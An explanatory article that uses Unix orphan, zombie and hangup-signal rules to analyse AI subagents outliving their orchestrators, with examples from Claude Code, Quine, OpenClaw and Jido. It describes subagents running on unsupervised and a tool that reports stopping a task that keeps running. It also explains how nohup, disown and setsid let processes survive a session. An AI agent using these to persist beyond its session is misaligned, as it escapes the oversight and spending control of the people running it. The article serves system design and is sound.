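# Orphan and zombie processes in Unix as a model for orphaned AI subagents

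## How do Unix processes and AI agents start their children?

In Unix and descendants such as Linux and macOS, an orphan process is a running program whose parent, the program that started it, has ended. A zombie process has ended, but its parent has not yet collected the record of how it ended. Both occur in normal operation, and Unix has had rules for them for about half a century. AI agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out actions for them, now start other agents to do parts of their work. Such a subagent can also outlive the agent that started it, or finish when nobody is left to read its results. How well the Unix rules apply to these cases depends first on how closely starting a subagent resembles starting a process.

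### Fork, exec, exit and wait

The kernel is the part of an operating system that shares the processor, memory and devices among running programs. It tracks each running program as a process and gives it a number, the process ID (PID). It also records the process's parent process ID (PPID), which the Linux manual page *credentials(7)* describes as the PID of the process that created it. If the parent exits first, the kernel gives the orphan a new parent, so its PPID changes.

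A process creates another by calling fork, which copies the caller. Both processes then continue from the same point in the same program. The code can immediately tell which process it is running in only by the value fork returns, which is the child's PID in the parent and 0 in the child. According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the two have separate memory that is identical at the moment of the fork, and later changes in one do not affect the other. Open files are a partial exception. The child gets its own copies of the parent's file descriptors, the small numbers by which a process refers to open files, pipes and network connections, but each copy refers to the same underlying open file, so if the child reads ten lines, the parent's next read begins at the eleventh.

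Fork alone only produces more copies of the same program. Exec replaces the program inside an existing process. A successful exec never returns, because the code that called it has been replaced. Most of the process's other attributes stay the same. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *exec(3p)*, which gives the text of the standard that Unix-like systems follow, lists the PID, the PPID, the process group, the working directory and the controlling terminal among those that carry over, and open files stay open unless the program has marked them for closing. A shell that runs a command therefore forks first, and the child then calls exec to become the command. Between the two calls, the child can redirect its output or change its process group.

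A process ends itself by calling exit with a number, the exit status. The parent receives only the lowest eight bits, a value from 0 to 255, and by convention 0 means success. The parent collects this status by calling wait, which blocks until one of its children ends, or returns at once if one already has. The parent can also tell from the result whether the child exited by itself or a signal killed it. According to the Linux man-pages' *wait(2)*, a parent can use an option to check without blocking, but a process can wait only for its own children, not for a grandchild or a sibling. Until the parent waits, an ended child remains in the kernel's process table as a zombie.

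A signal is a numbered notice that the kernel delivers to a process to interrupt it from outside. The kernel generates some signals itself, such as the SIGCHLD that a parent normally gets when a child ends. It delivers others because a process has called kill. Despite its name, kill can send any signal, either to one process or to a process group, a set of processes that usually belong to one command line. For most signals, the receiving program can accept the default action, ignore the signal, or catch it with a function of its own. SIGTERM, the ordinary request to terminate, ends a process by default, but a program can catch it to save its work first, or ignore it. According to the Linux manual page *signal(7)*, no program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, so a process that receives it cannot clean up.

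Signals carry very little information. If several copies of the same standard signal are sent while a process is blocking it, the process receives only one. At fork, a child inherits its parent's choices about how to handle signals. A later exec leaves ignored signals ignored but resets caught signals to their default action, because the functions that caught them disappeared with the old program.

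### What an AI agent is made of

A language model only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, uses the word "harness" for the runtime that executes the model's tool calls. Tools are the operations the harness offers, such as reading a file, running a shell command or fetching a web page. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, runs whatever tool call comes back, appends the result, and sends the longer conversation to the model again. This accumulated record is the session, and the context window is the limit on how much of it the model can take in at once.

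An agent starts another agent by using a tool. The agent that does this is called an orchestrator, and the one it starts is a subagent. Li and colleagues examined five widely used systems and found this capability documented, at least in part, in all of them. However, they judged that none of the eight Unix process mechanisms they compared had kept essentially the same behaviour among agents. Most of these judgements rest on analysis of documentation and design, and only a minority on experiments, so the count is better read as a warning against equating agents with processes than as a measurement.

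In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, the orchestrator's model starts a subagent by calling a tool named Agent with a message describing the task, according to Anthropic's documentation. The harness opens a new context window for the subagent and fills it with the subagent's own instructions, the task message and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions. It does not include the orchestrator's conversation. When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator receives its final report but not its intermediate steps.

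A foreground subagent blocks the orchestrator until it finishes, much as a blocking wait blocks a Unix parent. By default, subagents run in the background, so the orchestrator keeps working and receives the report later in a completion notification. This notification serves as both SIGCHLD and wait, but it carries prose instead of an eight-bit exit status. If a model API error ends a background subagent, the harness marks the subagent as failed and passes on the error's name with the subagent's last output.

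Fork fails when a user or the whole system has reached its maximum number of processes. Claude Code's Agent tool similarly returns an error when 20 subagents are already running. Subagents can nest three layers deep by default. A session can start any number of them over its lifetime.

Claude Code also uses the term "fork" for a subagent that inherits the orchestrator's entire conversation, and this resembles the Unix fork call. An ordinary subagent starts with new instructions and an empty history, so it is closer to a fork followed by an exec. Many finished subagents can resume under the same identifier with their history intact when the orchestrator sends them a message, whereas a Unix process cannot continue after it exits.

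### Three ways a subagent can exist

A subagent may run as its own operating system process. In that case, the kernel gives it a PID, records the orchestrator's process as its parent, and applies all the rules above to it. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, but the local harness holds the conversation and runs the loop, so killing the harness process stops the agent.

A subagent may also be an object inside the orchestrator's process. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) places the frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI in this category. Their agents are typically Python objects or coroutines (functions that take turns within one program), so the kernel manages them all as a single process. Such a subagent has no PID or exit status and cannot be sent a signal individually. It disappears when the orchestrator's process dies, so it cannot become an orphan. However, the commands it has started,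 such as a test suite or a web server, run as separate processes and can be orphaned.

Finally, a subagent may be a session that another program keeps alive, either a daemon (a background process with no terminal of its own) on the same machine or a service elsewhere. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes Claude Code's background sessions as full conversations that keep running with no terminal attached. In Anthropic's hosted product, described in *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the harness runs separately from the place where code executes, and the session is an append-only log. In the common design, the harness shares a container (an isolated environment) with the files it works on, so the run ends when the container does.

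The kernel on the user's machine does not record a parent for a remote session. At most, it has a record of a network connection, and signals sent to a local process do not travel over that connection. A remote session has a parent only if the service has stored one. Results can also return by different routes. Anthropic notes that subagents report to the conversation that started them, while sessions that a user dispatches from the agent view screen report only to the user.

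So the kernel's rules apply directly only to subagents that are processes. The harness or the service has to supply the rules for in-process objects and hosted sessions, and these may or may not match the Unix rules.

### Quine: an agent as a process

Quine, Ke's own system, is the clearest case of a subagent as a process, because every Quine agent is a process. All agents run the same executable, and an agent delegates by starting another copy of it. Each agent receives its mission, the instruction for what to do, as command-line arguments, and reads the material to work on from standard input. It writes its result to standard output and diagnostics to a separate error stream, and its exit status reports success or failure. Ordinary Unix commands follow the same conventions, so a user can place a Quine agent in the middle of a shell pipeline, or stop it with kill, without any agent-specific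 software.

The model in Quine has four tools: sh, fork, exec and exit. Quine's fork starts a child with a new mission and its own context window. Its exec adapts the Unix call for an agent whose context window is nearly full. The agent saves a summary of its progress and then replaces itself with a fresh copy of the program, which keeps the same PID, parent and half-read input but starts with an empty conversation. In one run on an input of 279,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the agent did this about twelve times.

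To test delegation, Ke had an agent search 1,000 files for anomalous content in eight turns, too few to check the files one by one. The agent looked at the directory structure and forked ten workers, each with its own part of the collection. Some of those workers forked another 25 in total, bringing the run to 36 sessions on three levels. Ke presents this single exploratory run as a feasibility demonstration and does not claim superior performance. Ke describes no trial in which a parent died before its children.

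One worker in that search started five children and then prepared to renew itself through exec. The kernel would still treat them as its children, since exec preserves the PID, but the model's new conversation would have no record of them. The worker therefore wrote their PIDs into the state it carried over. An agent's parenthood is recorded in both the kernel's process table and the model's context, and the record in the context can be lost while the kernel's remains.

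Ke counts child processes among the resources that exit releases if the parent does not wait, which is imprecise in a way that matters for orphans. When a process exits, the kernel releases its memory and open files, but a running child keeps running.

Ke also names two limits of the process model itself. The first concerns what Ke calls task-relative worlds. Unix can restrict which files a process may reach, but its permissions don't express which information is relevant to a task. A debugging agent needs to see logs and failing tests, while a planning agent on the same machine needs deadlines and owners. The second limit concerns revisable time. Processes only move forward, whereas an agent may abandon an approach and want to undo the file edits and withdraw the processes it started while keeping what it learned. Killing a process leaves the edits on disk and loses whatever was only in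 memory.

### A running example

The rules can be compared using a hypothetical example in which a user starts an orchestrator from a shell, and the orchestrator delegates work to subagents A, B and C. A and C each run as a separate process, as in Quine, and B is a session on a remote service.

| | PID | PPID | Process group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 4000 | not needed here | 4000 | waiting for the orchestrator |
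| Orchestrator | 4100 | 4000 | 4100 | running |
| Subagent A | 4101 | 4100 | 4100 | running |
| Test suite | 4102 | 4101 | 4100 | running |
| Subagent C | 4103 | 4100 | 4100 | finished, report unread |
| Subagent B | none | none | none | running remotely |

The shell forked to create process 4100 and placed it in a new process group, whose number is by convention the PID of its first member. Process 4100 then called exec to run the orchestrator's harness. The orchestrator started A, A started the test suite, and the orchestrator started C. Each new process inherited group 4100 from its parent, so one signal to the group can reach all four.

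The test suite is A's child, so the orchestrator cannot wait for it. If A were an object inside the orchestrator's process, the test suite's PPID would be 4100 and the table would have no row for A. C has exited, but the orchestrator has not yet waited for it, so the kernel still holds its exit status. The kernel's record of an ended process has no room for C's report, which is text. B appears in the kernel's tables only as a network connection that process 4100 has open.

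## What happens to a child when its parent dies, and who adopts it?

When a Unix process dies, its children keep running. *_Exit(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual specifies that a parent's termination does not directly end its children, and that their parent process ID changes to that of a system process, which each implementation chooses. Historically that process is init (PID 1). Programmers call this change reparenting and say that init adopts the orphan.

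A parent's death does not directly end its children, whether the parent called exit, crashed or received SIGKILL. If the parent controlled a terminal, however, the resulting hangup signal can end them.

Suppose someone kills the orchestrator in the running example, process 4100, with SIGKILL. The harness has no chance to save anything or to warn its subagents. The kernel closes the harness's open files, including the network connection to subagent B, sends SIGCHLD to the shell, and changes two PPIDs.

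| | PPID before | PPID after |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent A (4101) | 4100 | 1 |
| Test suite (4102) | 4101 | 4101 |
| Subagent C (4103, finished) | 4100 | 1 |
| Subagent B (remote) | none | none |

The test suite keeps its PPID because its own parent, A, is still alive. If A ends first, the kernel gives the test suite to init as well. The rule also covers zombies, so init must collect C's exit status.

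By default, the kernel does not notify A of the change. A's program can detect it by calling getppid, which returns the current PPID, and comparing the result with an earlier one. It cannot get the former parent's PID from the kernel, because the new number has overwritten the old one. The model that A's harness calls receives this information only if the harness checks the PPID and adds the result to the conversation. Otherwise, the model continues as if the orchestrator were still waiting for its report.

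Init can adopt a subagent's commands even when nothing has crashed. When Li and colleagues had Claude Code stop a background task, the tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running with init as its parent.

### Subreapers

Adoption by PID 1 caused trouble for service managers, programs that start long-running services and restart them when they fail. Many services forked twice to detach themselves from whatever had started them. For example, manager 500 starts a service as process 501, which forks 502, which forks 503. Then 501 and 502 exit. Process 503 provides the service, but it is now an orphan and its parent is init.

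According to the commit message for the Linux kernel's *prctl* change, signed by Lennart Poettering and Kay Sievers, the manager no longer received SIGCHLD when the service ended and could not wait for it. All information about the service disappeared once PID 1 had cleaned up after it.

Linux 3.4 introduced the subreaper in 2012. A process marks itself as a subreaper with a single system call. According to the Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, the kernel then gives each orphan to its nearest living ancestor that has the mark. If manager 500 is a subreaper, process 503 ends up with PPID 500 instead of 1. The subreaper receives SIGCHLD when the orphan ends and can wait for it, as if it had started the orphan itself. A process keeps the mark through exec, but its children do not inherit it through fork.

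The commit message includes process listings from before and after the change. Services such as polkitd first appear at the same level as dbus-daemon, a program that starts services on demand, and then beneath it. According to the message, waiting is better than asking the kernel for notices about particular PIDs because a dead child's data stay readable, and no new process can take its PID, until the manager waits.

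In the running example, a supervising daemon with PID 3900 might have started the shell and marked itself as a subreaper. In that case, the kernel makes the daemon A's new parent when the orchestrator dies. The shell is a nearer living ancestor, but the kernel skips it because it isn't marked as a subreaper.

The orchestrator's harness, process 4100, could also mark itself as a subreaper. If A died before the test suite finished, the harness would then adopt the suite and could wait for it, which a grandparent ordinarily cannot do. It would still have little more than a PID and a command line to go on, since A's reason for starting the tests was in A's conversation.

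A harness that does this should mark itself before it starts any children. According to Tikhomirov's (2017) patch to the *prctl.2* manual page, on older kernels, whether the descendants of an existing child went to the new subreaper depended on which marks their ancestors had at the time of the fork. Newer kernels also cover existing children.

An orphan cannot choose its adopter. In *daemon reparented / init --user*, Doekes started a background command on an Ubuntu desktop from a shell that exited at once. A per-user init with PID 2198, which was marked as a subreaper, adopted the command. Only the marked process can remove its own mark, so Doekes used administrator rights to attach a debugger to the per-user init and force it to make the call that removes the mark. PID 1 adopted the next orphan. On a desktop with a per-user init like this one, a program that checks for a PPID of 1 to detect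 the loss of its parent will normally miss it.

### Adoption inside a container

A container usually has its own PID namespace, which numbers its processes separately, starting at 1. Process 1 acts as the namespace's init. According to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*, it adopts the children of processes that die in the namespace, unless a subreaper is a closer ancestor. While the manual page was in draft, the kernel developer Eric Biederman (2013) confirmed in *For review* that a subreaper outside the container has no effect on adoption inside it. He wrote that, for reparenting, a subreaper acts like another namespace init among a process's ancestors.

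The namespace's init is whatever program the container starts first, which may be the orchestrator. In that case, A has a PPID of 1 from the beginning, while its parent is still alive. If the orchestrator then dies, the kernel sends SIGKILL to every other process in the namespace, so no orphans remain. If the container instead starts a small init program that starts the orchestrator, A survives the orchestrator's death and the small init adopts it.

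An orchestrator can also run outside a container and start A inside it. A's getppid call then returns 0, because the parent is not visible from the container. When the orchestrator dies, A's new parent is normally the init of the orchestrator's namespace, outside the container. But A still belongs to the container's namespace and dies if that namespace's init dies.

### What init does for an orphan

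As an adopter, init only waits for the orphan to end and collects its exit status. It does not give the orphan instructions, read its output, judge whether its work is still useful, or stop it. Init may end all processes, orphaned or not, when the machine shuts down.

This is enough for a conventional program, because its code, arguments and open files are in place from the start. A sort command that reads one file and writes another needs nothing more from the shell that started it. If it encounters a case its programmer did not foresee, it exits with an error, and a living parent could do little except read the exit status and perhaps run the command again.

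Reparenting only changes which process will collect the child's exit status. Some programs also exchange data with their parents while they run, usually through a pipe, and init does not take over the dead parent's end. If no other process has that end open, a child that reads from the pipe gets end-of-file, and one that writes to it receives SIGPIPE, a signal that terminates it by default.

### What a subagent needs from an adopter

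A subagent starts with a task written in prose, and its model decides how to carry the task out as it goes. Suppose the orchestrator told A to make the test suite pass, and A finds that two tests contradict each other. If the orchestrator has died and init has adopted A, A can't ask the orchestrator which test reflects the intended behaviour, so it has to guess, give up or wait for an answer that will not come.

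A also needs somebody to receive its report. If A writes the report to a pipe that only the orchestrator was reading, SIGPIPE kills A when it tries to write the result, after it has done all the work. If A writes to a file, the report survives, but someone has to know that the file exists and what question it answers.

Every further turn costs money because the harness calls a model, and the provider keeps billing the account whose key the harness uses after the orchestrator dies. An adopter has to decide whether the result is still worth paying for. It may also have to correct A, for example because the user no longer wants the feature under test, or stop A if the work has become pointless. Any process with the right permissions can kill A, but someone has to know that A is running and have a reason to stop it.

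How these needs arise depends on the form the subagent takes. If the subagent is a process, as A is, the kernel gives it a new parent, but that parent meets none of these needs.

A subagent that runs inside its orchestrator's process ends when that process ends. If the orchestrator is only one object in the process, however, the subagent can keep running after the orchestrator is gone. The kernel then has nothing to reparent, because no process has exited. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, runs its subagents in a shared process called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, its subagents keep running by default when the parent's run completes or times out.

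For a remote session such as B, the connection to the service closes, and the service may end the session or let it continue. If the service recorded the orchestrator as B's parent, it may keep that record even though the orchestrator no longer exists and can't be reached. Unix instead replaces the dead parent's process ID with that of a living process that has no connection with the work.

It can also be unclear whether an orchestrator has died, since its saved session may resume. In OpenClaw, a subagent's result can start a new turn in the parent's conversation even after the parent has finished its earlier turn. The subagent is fully orphaned only when that conversation is gone, for instance because the user has reset it.

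### Jido's rules for orphans

Jido, a framework for building agents in the programming language Elixir, has explicit rules for these cases. Its agents run on OTP, a set of libraries for supervising lightweight processes. The Erlang runtime manages these processes inside one operating system process, so Jido agents are in-process objects to the kernel. OTP treats a parent agent and its child as peers under one supervisor, and Jido records their parent-child relationship separately. The agents need not use a language model, and the workers in Jido's tutorial *Multi-Agent Orchestration* only fetch web pages.

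When a developer starts a child, an option called `on_parent_death` sets what happens if the parent dies:

- With `stop`, the default, the child shuts down.
- With `continue`, the child survives and gets no message about the death.
- With `emit_orphan`, the child survives and gets a message with the former parent's identifiers, the reason for the death, and the tag and metadata under which the parent had tracked it.

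The documentation recommends `stop` for most hierarchies and reserves survival for long-running or business-critical work.

If the child survives, Jido moves the reference to its parent from the current-parent field to a former-parent field. The orphan message comes only after this, so code that handles it cannot mistake the dead parent for a live one. The child can use the former-parent field to record whose work it was doing, which a Unix orphan can do only if it saved its PPID in advance. Adoption clears the former-parent field, so an application that needs the full history of an agent's parents has to store it separately.

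While the child is an orphan, the function that builds a message to the parent returns nothing. The tutorial's worker could lose work this way. It fetches a page, marks itself as completed and passes the page to that function, but stores only the page's address in its own state. If a developer set this worker to `continue` and the coordinator died during the fetch, the worker would finish successfully and the page would be lost. Keeping the child alive is useful only if it has somewhere else to put its result. The documentation suggests that an orphan's message handler might send a notice to an external channel, switch the work to background mode or wait for adoption.

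A new coordinator adopts a child by specifying its process identifier or agent ID. The child must be alive and have no current parent, and the adopter must not already use the chosen tag for another child. Jido then installs the new parent reference, starts monitoring the new parent and lets the child send it messages. If the adopter dies too, the child goes through the orphan procedure again.

Jido also keeps a copy of the relationship outside the child, so a child that crashes and restarts returns to its adopter and not to the parent that first started it. This copy disappears when the Jido instance stops, so these rules do not cover machine reboots.

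Jido does not automatically reconnect children when a parent restarts, because, according to its documentation, doing so would risk accidental dual ownership. If a replacement coordinator had adopted a child and the original then restarted and reclaimed it, both could send it work.

These rules restore communication, but they do not pass the old coordinator's plan to the new one. The new coordinator gets a tag and whatever metadata it supplies itself. In the documentation's example, the child's original metadata contain only its role, "crawler". A coordinator that uses a language model would also need the plan, so the developer would have to store it somewhere both coordinators can reach.

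### Process contracts in Solaris

Solaris had similar rules for processes long before Jido. The kernels of Solaris and its open-source descendant illumos can tie a set of processes to an owner through a process contract. The owner receives events from the set, such as a crash or the exit of the last member. According to the opening comment in illumos' *process.c*, a successor can adopt the contract if the original owner dies before the children.

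The owner of a process contract chooses in advance what happens to the processes in it when the owner dies. According to *PROCESS(5)*, a manual page in the illumos distribution OmniOS, one setting makes the kernel kill the processes if the contract loses its owner. Another passes the contract to a regent, a surrounding contract that holds it until a new owner adopts it. By default, neither is set, so the processes keep running and the contract has no owner. Jido, in contrast, stops the child by default.

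A process cannot adopt a contract that still has an owner, according to OmniOS's *CT_CTL_ADOPT(3CONTRACT)*. Jido has the same protection against dual ownership. On Solaris, the adopter must also belong to the contract that inherited the one being adopted, so no process can ever adopt a contract that was not inherited. Jido's listed conditions include no comparable limit on the adopter.

A new owner also receives the events still in the contract's queue, so it can learn about a crash that happened while the contract had no owner. Jido doesn't queue an orphan's messages for a future parent. In onnv-gate's *contract.c*, the Solaris service manager looks up the contracts it has inherited and adopts them, which lets it take back its services after a restart.

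### Who could adopt a subagent?

An agent system has several candidates for the role that init plays in Unix. They differ in which of the subagent's needs they can meet.

| Adopter | Answer questions and correct | Receive the report | Control spending | Stop the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init | no | exit status only | no | not as an adopter |
| Harness daemon | no | can store it | can apply a preset limit | yes |
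| Grandparent agent | with partial knowledge | yes | within its own budget | if it has a tool for this |
| Human user | yes | yes | yes | yes, when available |

A harness daemon, a long-lived program that runs the agents' sessions, is the easiest adopter to arrange. OpenClaw's Gateway does part of this job. It resumes subagents interrupted by a restart if it can restore the authority of the person who started the work. Otherwise, it reports the interruption through the normal route for results.

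This differs from Unix adoption because the subagent has stopped in the meantime, while a Unix orphan keeps running. A resumed subagent's last command may have finished, failed or never started, and OpenClaw's subagents check such uncertain outcomes before they continue. An earlier version of the code, OpenClaw's *subagent orphan recovery*, used "orphaned" for a session whose own run the restart had cut off, whether or not its parent still existed.

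The main objection to a daemon is that ordinary software cannot tell A which of the two contradictory tests is right, or judge whether A's report answers the original question. A daemon that runs every subagent in one process also interrupts all of them when it crashes. Similarly, when a namespace's init dies, the kernel kills every process in the namespace. OpenClaw can recover from saved sessions, but the killed processes cannot.

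A grandparent agent can at least read the report. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent announce* says that if the session that requested a result was itself a subagent and is now gone, the result goes to that session's own requester, when it is available. As under the subreaper rule, responsibility passes further up the same line of ancestors. But the grandparent receives more than an exit status. The message contains the task's label, its outcome and the subagent's final answer, with an instruction to review the result and continue any unfinished work. By default, it also gives the location of the full transcript.

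The grandparent delegated a larger task and may never have seen the child's smaller task. It can read the transcript, but this takes up space in its own context window. It may also have started a replacement for the dead parent, and the replacement may be repeating the same work. OpenClaw makes an exception for results that a parent asked to receive privately. If the user resets or replaces that parent's session before it has taken up the results, OpenClaw drops them instead of passing them on.

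The human user can best answer A's question, because the purpose of the tests depends on what the user wants. But the user's attention is limited. If all the first-level workers in Ke's file search had died, the user might have had to read 25 reports about parts of the collection that the dead workers had chosen. OpenClaw lets an operator resume an interrupted subagent by hand, but the operator is supposed to check first that the parent has not already replaced the work. That check takes time, and A has to wait or guess until the user returns.

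These roles can be split between adopters. A daemon could take custody at once, keep the session and its report, and apply a spending limit. An agent or the user could adopt the subagent later and decide what it should do. The regent in Solaris works much like this daemon, because it holds a contract without directing the processes in it. For a remote session such as B, the service would have to do the same, and it would need a record of both the dead orchestrator and the principal to determine whom to offer the session to.

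## What do sessions, process groups and the hangup signal do?

Ancestry determines which process adopts an orphan. The kernel also records the command line and login each process belongs to. It uses this record mainly to determine which processes receive the hangup signal, SIGHUP. An orphan can therefore survive its parent's death but still end when the user closes the terminal window.

### How groups and sessions nest

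A process group, such as group 4100 in the running example, usually holds the processes of one command line. The POSIX standard defines a session as a collection of process groups (The Open Group, 2024). A session typically contains everything a user has started from one login or terminal window. A new process joins its parent's process group and session.

A session can have one controlling terminal, and a controlling terminal belongs to exactly one session. The process that created the session is its leader. If the leader also connected the session to the terminal, it is the controlling process, which is usually a shell. At most one process group in the session is the foreground group. It can read from the terminal, and it receives the signals the user sends from the keyboard, such as SIGINT from Ctrl-C. The other groups are in the background, and the kernel normally stops a background process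 that tries to read from the terminal. A stopped process is paused and continues when it receives SIGCONT.

In the running example, the groups nest like this:

- Session 4000, attached to the user's terminal window
  - Group 4000, in the background: the shell (4000), which is the controlling process
  - Group 4100, in the foreground: the orchestrator (4100), subagent A (4101), the test suite (4102) and the finished subagent C (4103)

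Adoption does not change these memberships. If the orchestrator dies and init adopts A, A stays in group 4100 and session 4000, even though its new parent belongs to a different session.

### Where the name "hangup" comes from

Users once reached Unix machines over telephone lines. When the caller hung up or the line dropped, the modem lost the carrier signal. According to Fujitsu's *Modem disconnect*, the controlling process then receives SIGHUP and by default ends. Later attempts to read from the terminal return end-of-file, so a program that ignores the signal can still detect the loss. The terminal setting CLOCAL disables this behavior.

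The hangup signal goes to the controlling process rather than the foreground group because, according to Oracle's *STREAMS Programming Guide*, the controlling process is responsible for attaching terminals to the session and releasing them.

Terminal windows and SSH connections have mostly replaced modems. They use pseudo-terminals, which imitate a terminal line in software, and the kernel treats closing the window as a dropped line. As with modems, the kernel cannot distinguish a user who has finished from one with a bad connection.

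### The kernel's two rules

A hangup by itself reaches only the shell. Whether other processes receive SIGHUP depends on two rules that apply when a process ends, for whatever reason. The POSIX Programmer's Manual gives them as follows:

- If a controlling process ends, the kernel sends SIGHUP to every process in the foreground group of its terminal.
- If the end of a process causes a process group to become orphaned, and any member of that group is stopped, the kernel sends SIGHUP and then SIGCONT to every process in the group.

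A process group is orphaned when no member has a parent in a different group of the same session. Such a parent is normally the shell, which can stop and resume the group when the user asks.

A process group can contain an orphan without being orphaned itself. If A dies, init adopts the test suite, so the suite is an orphan. Group 4100 is still not orphaned, because it contains the orchestrator, whose parent is the shell. The shell's own group is orphaned from the start, even though the shell is not an orphan, because the program that started the shell belongs to another session.

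The orphaned-group rule exists because a stopped process needs someone to resume it. Once a group loses its connection to the shell, the shell no longer has a record of it, and stopped members would, in the standard's words, "languish forever". SIGHUP ends them by default. SIGCONT has to follow because a stopped process does not act on SIGHUP until it continues. The standard does not require these signals when a process orphans a group by moving to another group or session, because a program does that deliberately.

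Both rules combine older practices. In System V, the kernel sent SIGHUP when what was essentially a controlling process ended. In 4.2BSD, the kernel did not, but a system daemon usually detected this and arranged for the signal. Harris (1986), in *P1003 job control proposal*, identified the daemon as init and added that the call it used, vhangup, also cut off terminal access for any process that still had the terminal open. Harris could think of only one sort of program that would try to use a terminal after its user had logged out, a Trojan horse. That argument was about access to the terminal, which a program does not need to keep running.

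4.2BSD also sent SIGHUP and SIGCONT to each stopped child of a process that exited. POSIX extended this to the whole process group, including members that are still running.

The GNU C Library manual states the orphaned-group rule more broadly than POSIX does. According to the manual, the processes in a group receive SIGHUP when the group becomes an orphan, whether or not any of them is stopped. Under this rule, an orchestrator's death would normally end its running subagents too, whereas under POSIX it does not.

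Michael Kerrisk's short program *pgsjc/orphaned_pgrp_SIGHUP.c* shows when the kernel signals an orphaned process group. It starts one child for each argument, and each child either stops itself or waits. The parent exits after three seconds, which orphans the group. If one of two children has stopped itself, the kernel signals both. If both are only waiting, neither receives a signal, and a timer ends them after a minute.

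Systems have not always followed the standard. *POSIX orphaned process groups* (Lillqvist, 1991) describes a case on HP-UX 7.0 in which a process created a new session, started a child and exited. The child started several programs. When Lillqvist stopped one of them and another exited, the stopped one resumed. According to a reply Lillqvist received, HP-UX sent the signals whenever a member of an orphaned group exited, even if the group had always been orphaned. The workaround was to keep the first process alive and move the child into its own group, which then had a parent in the same session.

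### Four endings for the running example

Both the kernel and the shell can send SIGHUP, and shells differ in when they send it. The table applies to bash and to programs that leave SIGHUP at its default action.

| Event | SIGHUP from the kernel | SIGHUP from bash | A and the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator alone is killed | none | none | keep running |
| The orchestrator is killed while A is stopped | to group 4100, then SIGCONT | none | end |
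| The terminal closes | to the shell, then to group 4100 | to group 4100 | end |
| The shell exits normally, with the orchestrator in the background | none to group 4100 | none by default | keep running |

**If only the orchestrator is killed**, the kernel normally sends no hangup, because the shell is the controlling process. The orchestrator's death does orphan group 4100, since it was the only member whose parent was in another group of the same session. But no member is stopped, so the kernel doesn't signal the group.

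The shell then takes back the terminal and shows its prompt. Group 4100 is now in the background, where Ctrl-C no longer reaches it, and if A tries to read from the terminal, the read fails with an error. Bash treats the job as finished because the orchestrator was the only process in it that bash had started. If the user closes the window an hour later, bash therefore doesn't pass SIGHUP on to group 4100, and the kernel signals only the foreground group, which is now the shell's own. So A can outlive both its orchestrator and the window where the user started the work.

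The exception is an orchestrator that the user starts with the shell's exec command. It replaces the shell, keeping the shell's PID and its role as controlling process. When it dies, the kernel sends SIGHUP to the foreground group, including any subagents still in it. Kerrisk also uses exec in another demonstration, *disc_SIGHUP.c*, which shows the foreground group receiving SIGHUP when its terminal disconnects.

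**The orchestrator is killed while A is stopped.** This can happen if the user presses Ctrl-Z, which stops every process in the foreground group, and then sends SIGKILL only to the orchestrator, process 4100. The group becomes orphaned with stopped members, so A and the test suite receive SIGHUP and SIGCONT. The test suite would receive both signals even if only A had been stopped.

If A's harness ignores SIGHUP, the SIGCONT resumes A. The subagent, which the user had paused on purpose, then runs without an orchestrator. A harness that catches SIGHUP could instead save the conversation and exit.

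When the terminal closes, the kernel sends SIGHUP to the shell. According to the bash manual (GNU, *3.7.6 Signals*), an interactive bash then sends SIGHUP to all its jobs, running or stopped, before it exits. It also sends SIGCONT to the stopped ones. Ramey (2023), who maintains bash, compares this in *Handling of SIGHUP* to catching a fatal signal in order to do some processing first. Because bash is the controlling process, the kernel also sends SIGHUP to the foreground group when bash exits. Group 4100 therefore receives the signal from both bash and the kernel.

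If the orchestrator had been running in the background, only bash's signal would have reached it. The shell tcsh does not send one, according to the Fedora Linux proposal *KillUserProcesses=yes by default*. Bash cannot send one either if someone has killed it with SIGKILL. In both cases, a background orchestrator and its subagents can keep running after the terminal is gone.

B's service sees only a closed connection, which is close to what a modem reported when it lost the carrier.

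**The shell exits normally.** The shell in the running example is waiting for the orchestrator, so the user first has to move the orchestrator to the background. When the user then types `exit`, bash does not signal its jobs by default. It does so only in an interactive login shell with `huponexit` enabled, according to GNU's *6.3.3 Interactive Shell Behavior*. The kernel signals the foreground group, which is now the shell's own. The shell's exit also orphans group 4100, but the kernel does not signal that group because none of its members is stopped.

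The same background orchestrator therefore ends if the user closes the window but keeps running if they type `exit`, a difference few users are likely to expect.

Ctrl-C can also fail to end a process in the foreground group. Non-interactive bash does not use job control by default, so commands it starts in the background ignore SIGINT. If a harness runs its commands through such a shell, a web server that A started in the background survives the Ctrl-C that ends A, even though both are in the foreground group. SIGHUP would still end the server.

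### Declaring that a process should outlive its session

Unix users have several ways to keep a program running after they leave, and these methods work at different points in the chain from the terminal to the process.

The `nohup` command sets SIGHUP to be ignored and then calls exec to become the user's program. This setting survives fork and exec, so starting the orchestrator with `nohup` also protects A and the test suite, unless one of these programs changes the setting for itself. The user has to decide to use `nohup` before starting the program. It doesn't protect against other signals, so SIGTERM still ends the program.

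Bash's `disown` works on a job that is already running. It removes the job from bash's job list, or with `-h` only marks it, so that bash does not send it SIGHUP. It does not stop the kernel from sending SIGHUP. `disown` is usually enough for a running background job, because the kernel sends its signal to the foreground group when the shell dies. The kernel can still send SIGHUP to a stopped job under the orphaned-group rule.

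The setsid system call moves the calling process into a new session with no controlling terminal. The process becomes the leader of that session and of a new process group within it. It then no longer receives the hangup signal when the old terminal disconnects, or the signal bash sends to its old group. Because setsid fails if the caller already leads a process group, programs commonly fork first and call setsid in the child.

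Setsid doesn't change the PPID, so if A called setsid, the orchestrator would still be its parent and could still wait for it. But closing the terminal would kill the orchestrator and leave A running. A harness that puts subagents in their own sessions, perhaps to keep them away from the user's keyboard, makes them more likely to become orphans.

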